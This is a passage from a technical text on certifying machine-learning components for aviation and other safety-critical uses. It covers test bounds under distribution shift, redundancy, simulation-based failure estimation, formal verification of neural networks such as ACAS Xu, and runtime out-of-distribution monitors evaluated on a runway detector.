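Hoeffding's inequality describes the distribution that the test images came from. To see what happens to the guarantee in service, let $e(x)$ be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 elsewhere, as before, and assume covariate shift. The error rate then changes by

$$R_{\text{op}}-R_{\text{test}}=\int\big(p_{\text{op}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)\big)\,e(x)\,dx$$

This is largest if the model is wrong on exactly those images that have become more common. In that case the integral equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

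$$D=\frac12\int\big|p_{\text{op}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)\big|\,dx,\qquad R_{\text{op}}\le R_{\text{test}}+D$$

If the distance is 0.05, a model with a tested error rate of 0.1% may therefore have an error rate of up to 5.1% in service. This could happen if one image in twenty showed a kind of glare absent from the test set and the model got every such image wrong.

The bound is a worst case and often far too pessimistic. In the earlier example of the runway network, dusk images rose from 5% of the total to half, a distance of 0.45. The bound allows an error rate of 47%, but the actual rate was 10.5%. This pessimism is hard to avoid for rare failures. To carry over a guarantee of one error in a billion images, developers would have to know that the two distributions differ by less than a billionth, and they could not feasibly collect enough images to show that. EASA's *guidance for Level 1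 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges for machine learning in aviation.

Flying more hours does not solve this problem if the conditions differ from those the safety claim covers. For example, three billion hours over Arizona would not support a claim about winter landings in Norway.

### Sharing the target between two channels

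If designers make sure that no single component can cause a catastrophe, no component has to meet the strictest limit by itself. Suppose an aircraft has two independent systems for finding the runway, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. Each system needs only 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which 100 aircraft could complete in a year by flying 3,000 hours each.

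This calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. If $\lambda$ is the chance that one channel fails in a given hour and $\beta$ is the shared fraction, the chance of losing both is about

$$\beta\lambda+\big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2=10^{-7}+9.8\times10^{-11}$$

The shared cause accounts for almost all of the pair's failures, at a rate of one in 10 million per hour, which makes the pair about a thousand times less reliable than the first calculation suggested. Reducing the failures that affect only one channel would make almost no difference. To meet the limit of one in a billion, the designers would have to reduce the shared fraction from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

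Testing can't easily reveal such a small fraction. Butler and Finelli use nearly the same numbers in an example with three versions of a program. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate about three system failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate was more than 300 times higher.

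Having separate teams write programs does not guarantee that the programs will fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two runway detectors are each wrong on 10% of dark images and never wrong on bright ones, and 1% of images are dark. Each detector is then wrong on one image in 1,000. Even if their errors on dark images are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of those, which is one image in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that multiplying their overall error rates would give.

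The architecture argument is therefore sound, but it requires engineers to show that shared causes rarely make the channels fail together, rather than that a single component rarely fails. It is most convincing when the channels work on different principles. A low sun that blinds a camera does not affect a satellite receiver, and engineers can check the remaining shared causes, such as power supply and software updates, one at a time. They have no comparable list of shared causes for two neural networks that process the same scene.

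### Searching for failures in simulation

A computer can simulate more flying in a night than a fleet completes in years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. They add that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment, and the program that decides whether each result is correct, can be trusted.

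Developers of collision-avoidance systems have the most experience with this method, as the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes. Researchers used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build statistical models of how aircraft meet, then drew simulated encounters from those models. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If one encounter in a billion ended this way, a reliable estimate of that rate would take billions of simulations.

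Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of encounter $\tau$ in the model of normal traffic and $q(\tau)$ is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\tau_i\text{ is a failure}]$$

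Suppose all failures occur in one kind of encounter, which makes up one in a million encounters. Engineers run 10,000 simulations, half of them of this kind, and see 50 failures. They weight each failure by $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two millionths, which gives an estimated rate of one failure in 100 million encounters. With plain sampling, 10,000 runs would almost certainly have shown no failures.

Choosing what to oversample is harder when a failure needs a long sequence of small disturbances. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained networks to choose each disturbance based on the system's current state. Their method estimated failure probability more accurately than plain sampling on four simulated systems.

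In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied related methods to a neural network that detects runways. Their program rendered a runway image, checked whether the network found the runway, and used the results so far to choose the next image. The company Xwing was using the method to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. But the search varied only the aircraft's distance and angle of descent, so the resulting failure probability does not account for changes in anything else, such as the light.

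All these estimates depend on the model of normal operation. If the dangerous encounters in the example are ten times more common than engineers estimated from the radar data, the true failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and running more simulations does not correct this error.

Other methods search for failures without estimating their rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that finding a failure shows that it is possible, but neither finding one nor finding none shows whether the failure rate is within a limit. A search can still be very useful for finding faults to fix.

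Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested the conventional software that switches search-and-rescue drones between flight modes such as take-off, hovering and landing. Their tool sent commands at awkward moments and added disturbances such as GPS noise. It ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, and 77 ended in failure. The researchers grouped these failures into 11 cases, three of which were false alarms caused by mistakes in the program that checked the results.

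In one of the eight real cases, the drone ignored a command to hand control to the human pilot during take-off. This happened in all 20 runs when the command came within the first second, in 65% of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none when it came later. The system's developers had found only one of the eight cases over 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

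The researchers then tried six of the cases on a real drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between modes and nearly crashed before the test pilot took over. The two that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an automatic response when the drone crosses it. In the simulator, the drone did not respond to the pilot's command after crossing the boundary, but in flight it did.

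These flights show that the simulator produced some failures that were not real. They could not show how many real failures the simulator missed, because the researchers flew only cases that had already failed in simulation. The researchers also designed the tests around known hazards, so the 77 failures in 11,160 tests are not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

The gap can be at least as large for learned components. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a learned drone controller flew through a moving gap in 99.3% of attempts in the simulator used for training but only 81% in a more realistic one. It also failed in two real flights. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) proposes a way to combine simulated tests with tests on the target system. The method uses a few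 target tests to learn which simulated failures to trust, then chooses the next tests accordingly. In driving and robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as the comparison methods.

Real flights are therefore most useful for checking the simulator. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters, far too few to measure a rare failure rate. They used the data to correct their simulation tools and to find problems with the alerts.

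### Adding other evidence to the tests

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone. They also know how a team developed a product and how similar products have performed, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. But when failures must be very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that its developers can test for only 1,000 hours. Even if it never fails during the test, the developers can conclude that it meets this target only if they essentially believed so before the test began.

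A good development record does not justify such a strong belief. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, the formula gives the next product about a 92% chance of meeting its target, or one chance in twelve of missing it. The formula also assumes the next project resembles the earlier ones.

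For a small conventional program, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better use for evidence of careful development and checking, which may support a claim that the program probably contains no faults at all. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs. This reasoning does not help with most neural networks, because developers usually know that their network makes errors, sometimes even on its own training images. A mathematical proof can rule out particular kinds of error over a stated range of inputs, but engineers still have to estimate how often the remaining errors occur.

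The airborne software standard avoids the problem by setting no numerical failure rate for software. A July 1992 draft of DO-178B explained that methods for estimating such rates "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected that the rules then require a very low failure rate but accept evidence that cannot establish it. Others have since cited their argument to defend the standard, reasoning that nobody should require a number that cannot be demonstrated. Both sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether regulators should state the remaining uncertainty as a probability. Littlewood and Strigini are right that leaving out the number does not remove the uncertainty.

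One option is to set a less demanding requirement for the first years of service, though how much risk to accept is still an open decision. Experience in service would then add to the evidence, but slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could rule out a rate of one failure per million hours after one year without a failure, but would need 1,000 years without a failure to rule out one per billion hours.

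## What a mathematical proof about a neural network covers

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification asks about a whole set of inputs at once: for every input in this region, does the output satisfy this property? If $A$ is the region and $B$ the set of acceptable outputs, a verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x)\in B\quad\text{for every }x\in A$$

or to find an input in $A$ that breaks the rule, called a counterexample. NASA's Guillaume Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, calls such a statement a contract. A proof holds however rare an input is, so it avoids the main difficulty with testing. But it covers only the region and the property that somebody wrote down. That is feasible for a network that reads five numbers from sensors and much harder for one that reads a camera.

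### Two units by hand

Take a network with one input $x$, two ReLU units and one output $y$:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. This is true because $y$ is the distance of $x$ from zero. A verifier cannot try every value of $x$, so it calculates bounds. The simplest kind, interval bounds, treats each unit separately. Each of $h_1$ and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails even though the property holds. The upper bound of 2 assumes that both units can reach 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. In a deep network, this overestimate grows from layer to layer until the bounds may be useless.

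One remedy is to split the region at $x=0$. When $x$ is positive or zero, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ lies between 0 and 1. When $x$ is negative, $y$ also lies between 0 and 1, so the property holds throughout the region. But each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce about $2\times10^{90}$ cases.

The other remedy is to use bounds that depend on $x$. Between −1 and 1, a sloping line lies above each unit:

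$$h_1\le\frac{x+1}{2},\qquad h_2\le\frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the verifier adds these bounds, $x$ cancels and leaves $y\le1$, which proves the property without splitting. The best current tools calculate sloping bounds of this kind and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### ACAS Xu

The classic example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses which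 network to use based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

A computer can check every entry in a finite table, but a network also produces advice for all the values in between. Earlier tests of the system simulated 1.5 million encounters, but they could not rule out a fault between the entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. Reluplex searches for a counterexample to the property being checked. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time, splitting a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. If all the constraints hold at once, it has found a counterexample, and if it runs out of cases, none exists and the property is proved. Often, only about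 a tenth of the units had to be split.

The researchers wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching head-on at high speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in under eight hours altogether. Another was that a network should advise either a weak left turn or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was to turn weakly left. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither, contrary to the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

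Reluplex ran out of time checking one property, that a certain network would never advise a strong turn. Another property did not hold for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property had not accounted for. Writing a correct property can therefore be difficult even with five inputs and a well-understood task.

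### What verifiers handle in 2026

These results are now out of date. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on standard problems and equally priced hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

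| Network | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
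| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Second Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its queries are to settle. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the transformers, but in some of its queries only a single pixel can change. In the transformer queries every pixel can change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the transformer and object-classifier queries, had removed many easy ones, so the unsettled shares overstate the difficulty of typical queries. The last row shows that a counterexample can be easier to find than a proof, since one bad input is enough to disprove a property.

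Training a network to be easier to verify may make it less accurate. One classifier trained this way was right on 83.5% of small photographs. For 66% of all the photographs, a verifier could prove that it stayed right when every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, while the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding agent in two months, had none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. Almost none of the properties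 in that set are false, so it is unlikely to expose a tool that reports false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make the results far more useful as evidence for a regulator.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

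Each ACAS Xu property describes a single output of the network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the positions the network receives next. Reachability analysis accounts for this loop by tracking every state the aircraft could be in, step by step.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from all the states that count as a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each set of these states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft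 got that far apart, they had found a path from a normal start to a near mid-air collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings, then used finer rounding whenever the proof failed.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows the advice immediately, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They still found collisions when the system used the original, unrounded networks. Bad sensors or slow pilots could not have caused these collisions, and the proofs about single outputs had not ruled them out. When Bak and Tran restricted the speed of the aircraft receiving the advice, they could prove the rounded system safe.

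### No formula for fog

For a network that reads images, the usual region is a box around one picture. Every pixel $x_i$ may change by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

A proof over this box covers slight sensor noise but not fog, a new runway or a dirty lens, which can change pixels by far more than the 2 or 8 brightness levels in the competition. Enlarging the box does not help. Suppose runway markings have a brightness of 220 and the asphalt around them 120. If $\varepsilon$ is 50, the box includes a picture in which both are 170 and the markings have vanished. No network could find them in that picture, so the property is false, and the verifier correctly reports a counterexample that no weather would produce. Engineers need a region that contains the foggy pictures but leaves out the impossible ones. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*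 (2024) identifies two obstacles: there is no established method for modelling the range of images a system might meet, and the high dimension of images adds to the difficulty.

One reply is to describe the change by a physical parameter instead of by pixels. If a lamp's brightness multiplies every pixel of a picture $x_0$ by the same factor $b$, the possible pictures are

$$x(b)=b\,x_0,\qquad 0.8\le b\le1.2$$

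An engineer can add this formula in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier handles one input instead of thousands. The proof then assumes that the formula is right and that nothing else changes, but a real lamp also moves shadows and creates glare. The proof covers only the part shown in $x_0$.

Camera movement is harder to express mathematically. In a VNN-COMP problem called MetaRoom, researchers used a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel changes as a camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 queries and found counterexamples to six, but the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A knock could turn a robot's camera by 5 degrees, which is 20,000 times that rotation. The method also needs an accurate scan, which an airport or factory may not have for every scene.

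### Proofs over generated images

The other approach is to learn the set of images from examples. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small version of TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft. They trained a second network, a generator, to draw the runway picture for a given position and heading, because describing the set directly would have required them to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Two further inputs control details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input, so the combined network has four inputs instead of the controller's 128 pixels.

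The analysis divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier calculates the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause. The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft might enter next. For example, an aircraft 2.00 to 2.17 metres from the centreline, pointing 4.5 to 5 degrees back towards it and moving at 5 metres per second, will be between 1.56 and 1.78 metres away a second later if it holds its heading. The analysis marks every cell that overlaps the possible range, so it includes every state the aircraft can reach and possibly some that it cannot.

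When the aircraft started anywhere across the runway's width with a heading error below 10 degrees, its set of possible states shrank to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starts in which the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, and probably had no time to turn.

Rounding to cells causes the same kind of slack as using interval bounds does. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces it by analysing several steps in one calculation. With cells twice as wide and high, single-step analysis could not prove the taxiing aircraft safe at three seconds, but two-step analysis could.

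All these guarantees apply only to the pictures the generator can produce. If it produces impossible pictures, the proof may fail on cases that could never occur, so Sydney Katz and colleagues narrowed the generator's inputs. A generator that leaves out real pictures is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without covering them. One of their trial generators produced almost only the gaps between centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have been mathematically valid but would not have covered most views of the dashes.

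They checked for such omissions by measuring how far each of their 10,000 training pictures lay from the nearest picture the generator could draw. This check can reveal a poor generator but not a gap in the training pictures, which all came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The earlier TaxiNet tests found failures at dawn and at a runway intersection, and a proof over these pictures would not necessarily cover either. Brat warns that in tasks such as runway identification, pictures in service will probably differ statistically from training pictures.

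There is still no way to show that a generator covers the pictures a camera will really take, and faster verifiers will not provide one. In VNN-COMP 2026, nine tools settled all 60 queries about a taxiing controller joined to a generator in this way. The winner also settled 20 of 21 queries about generators that draw a vehicle ahead of a car, in networks with up to 68 million parameters.

### Which components suit proof

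Mathematical proof suits networks that have a modest number of measured inputs and must follow a rule that engineers can state without listing examples. Networks that compress collision-avoidance tables fit this description, and so do networks that estimate a part's remaining life. For the remaining-life networks, Collins Aerospace proposed checking that the estimate moves in the right direction when an input changes and stays within an expected range for given conditions.

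In a factory, engineers could prove that raising the oven temperature at the same conveyor speed never lowers the resin-curing model's estimate. But the proof would remain valid even if a change of resin made the estimate wrong, because the proven property does not cover the type of resin. Some properties do not need a proof. If a steering command must never exceed 20 degrees, a line of ordinary code after the network can enforce the limit.

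Runway finders, inspection cameras and robot policies that work from images are poor candidates for mathematical proof, because they mainly need to be right about scenes that nobody can define mathematically. Engineers might still prove something about the surrounding system, such as that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway as long as the network's position error remains below one metre. They would then need statistical evidence of how often the error exceeds a metre, and for how long.

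## Runtime monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks each input after a component enters service, when most tests and proofs are finished, and decides whether the rest of the system may use the component's output. The correct answer isn't available in operation, so the monitor relies on signs that tend to accompany errors, such as an odd-looking image or an unusual pattern inside the network. Most monitors calculate a score and reject the input if the score passes a threshold. Each kind of score misses some kinds of error. In a public experiment on runway images, three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, but the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

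### Scores from the network's output

The cheapest score is softmax confidence, which a classifier calculates anyway. One of its weaknesses is that softmax keeps only the differences between the network's outputs. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%, and so do outputs of 12, 11 and 10. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on their overall size:

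$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the output for class $k$, and $T$ is a constant, usually 1. The first set of outputs has an energy of −2.4 and the second −12.4. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the monitor rejects inputs whose energy is high. In one example, a classifier of animals and vehicles was 99% confident about a photograph of a house number and 100% confident about a familiar photograph, but their energies were −7.1 and −11.2. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, monitors using softmax confidence accepted 51% of unfamiliar images, and those using energy accepted 33%, averaged over six collections.

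The energy score fails to flag unfamiliar inputs that produce large outputs. In the earlier example of an image with every pixel multiplied by ten, the outputs become 20, 10 and 0, and the energy falls from −2.4 to −20. The monitor would therefore treat the scaled image as more familiar than the original.

### Distances between features

Other monitors use the network's last internal layer, which describes each input by a list of numbers, its feature $z$. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

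$$D(z)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Here, $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features normally vary around these averages. Dividing by the normal variation makes the distance sensitive to small but unusual changes. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first and 25 for the second. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) describes using the same rule to flag kinds of fault that were not in a classifier's training data.

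This distance often fails on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. It fails because every direction in the feature space adds a term to the sum, including directions in which the unfamiliar input is normal. For a familiar input with 500 independent directions, the terms add up to about 500, give or take 32. An unfamiliar input that lies four standard deviations out in one direction adds only 16, which is well within that variation. Ren and colleagues subtracted the distance to the training data as a whole, which cancels most of the uninformative terms. On one difficult pair of image collections, this raised AUROC from 75% to 81%. Fine-tuning a large pretrained network on the familiar images helped more, raising the AUROC of the original distance to 94%.

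The formula also assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this statistically and found that they did not. Researchers are still adjusting the method, and *MahaVar* (2026) describes a variant that rescales every feature to the same length so that the assumption fits better. Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption and measured the distance from the new feature to the $k$-th nearest training feature, again after rescaling:

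$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

PatchCore, the factory inspection method, works in much the same way on patches of an image. The table shows how many unfamiliar images each score accepted in Sun and colleagues' tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Photographs of places | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
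| Energy | 54% | 55% | 43% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 23% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28% | 27% | 48% | 29% |

Nearest neighbours had the best average, but Mahalanobis distance was far better on house numbers and far worse on places. An engineer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't use such a table to choose a score. Training the network differently cut the nearest-neighbour average to 11%, but the monitor still accepted 39% of photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training images.

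Both distances depend on what the network has learned to represent. If a network has learned to ignore colour, a part in the wrong colour produces the same features as a good part, so neither distance will change.

### Reconstruction error and boxes

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. Engineers train it on normal data and use the average squared difference between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$ as the score:

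$$L(x,\hat x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2$$

This score needs no access to the monitored network, but it assumes that the autoencoder restores abnormal inputs badly. For example, an oven might have two thermometers that normally agree and read between 180 and 200 degrees. A simple autoencoder might store only their average reading. If the readings are 190 and 194, it restores both as 192, and the total error is 4. If both are 400, it restores them perfectly, and the error is zero.

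Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that at any distance from the training data, there are inputs that a linear autoencoder restores without error, so reconstruction error can't identify them as unfamiliar. They found the same behaviour in experiments with non-linear autoencoders.

Box abstraction has nearly the opposite weakness. The monitor records the smallest value $l_i$ and the largest value $u_i$ that each number in an internal layer takes on the training data, and accepts a new input if all its numbers lie within these limits:

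$$B=\{v\mid l_i\le v_i\le u_i\ \text{for every } i\}$$

In the example of the two thermometers, the box would reject a pair of readings at 400. It would accept 180 on one and 200 on the other, even though the two never differ that much in normal operation, because each reading is normal by itself. *Outside the Box* (2019) reduces this problem by sorting the training data into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) describes a version with a margin around every box, which prevents some false alarms but also lets in more unfamiliar inputs. The check is very fast because it needs only two comparisons per number for each box.

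### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Take a network that predicts the horizontal position of a runway corner. Engineers run it on $n$ labelled images that it did not train on and sort the sizes of its errors. For a failure probability of $\alpha$, they pick the error $\hat q$ in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The range for a new image and its guarantee, which *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) derives, are

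$$C(x)=[\,f(x)-\hat q,\ f(x)+\hat q\,],\qquad P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 images and $\alpha$ at 5%, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest error. If the new image is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This argument works for any network and any distribution of images.

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as a joint probability that stays the same when the data are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but summer images followed by an image from a winter flight are not, because the winter image differs systematically from the rest.

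The guarantee is also an average over all images, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Suppose the range contains the right answer for 98% of midday images and 38% of dusk images, and that 5% of images show dusk and the rest show midday. The average is then the guaranteed 95%, but it falls to 68% in winter if half of the images show dusk. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the images that a monitor accepts.

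For very rare failures, the method has the same limit as testing. With $n$ labelled images, the smallest failure probability it can guarantee with a finite range is $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing one in a million requires 999,999 images.

The range above has the same width for every image, so it can't show which images to reject. A common variant scales the range by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, so a monitor can reject images whose range is too wide. But a network may give a low uncertainty estimate for an unfamiliar image, and the range will then be narrow and wrong.

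### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in series on LARD, the runway dataset described earlier. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small version of a fast object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 0.7, measured as intersection over union.

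Each monitor checked one of the three boundaries:

- The design-domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. It assumed that satellite and motion sensors supply these values in flight.
- The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
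- The model-scope monitor used box abstraction on the numbers in the detector's last layer. Dario and colleagues built its boxes only from training images on which the detector was correct.

Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the monitors reject image $x$ and 0 if they accept it. With $f(x)$ as the detector's answer and $y$ as the right one, the experiment measured three shares of the $n$ test images:

$$\text{safety gain}=\frac1n\,\#\{f(x)\ne y,\ m(x)=1\}$$

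$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac1n\,\#\{f(x)\ne y,\ m(x)=0\}$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac1n\,\#\{f(x)=y,\ m(x)=1\}$$

Safety gain is therefore the share of images on which the monitors catch an error. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard is the detector's error rate without monitors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
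|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Design domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| Input and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 72.7% | 18.0% |
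| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halve the residual hazard. However, they accept only 5,920 of 10,000 images, and the outputs for 1,050 of those are wrong. An accepted output is therefore only slightly more trustworthy than one produced without the monitors.

Much of the fall in residual hazard comes from accepting fewer images. Rejecting the same number at random would reduce it to 12.0%, compared with 10.5% for the real monitors. The model-scope monitor is the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejects are ones the model got wrong, against 21% for the input monitor. Adding the input monitor to the other two raises the availability cost by almost 11 percentage points without making the accepted outputs more reliable.

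The comparison makes the design-domain monitor look slightly worse than it is. The monitor enforces the conditions for which engineers designed the detector, and the correct outputs it rejects come from outside those conditions. On an approach that stays inside the cone, it should cause almost no loss of availability.

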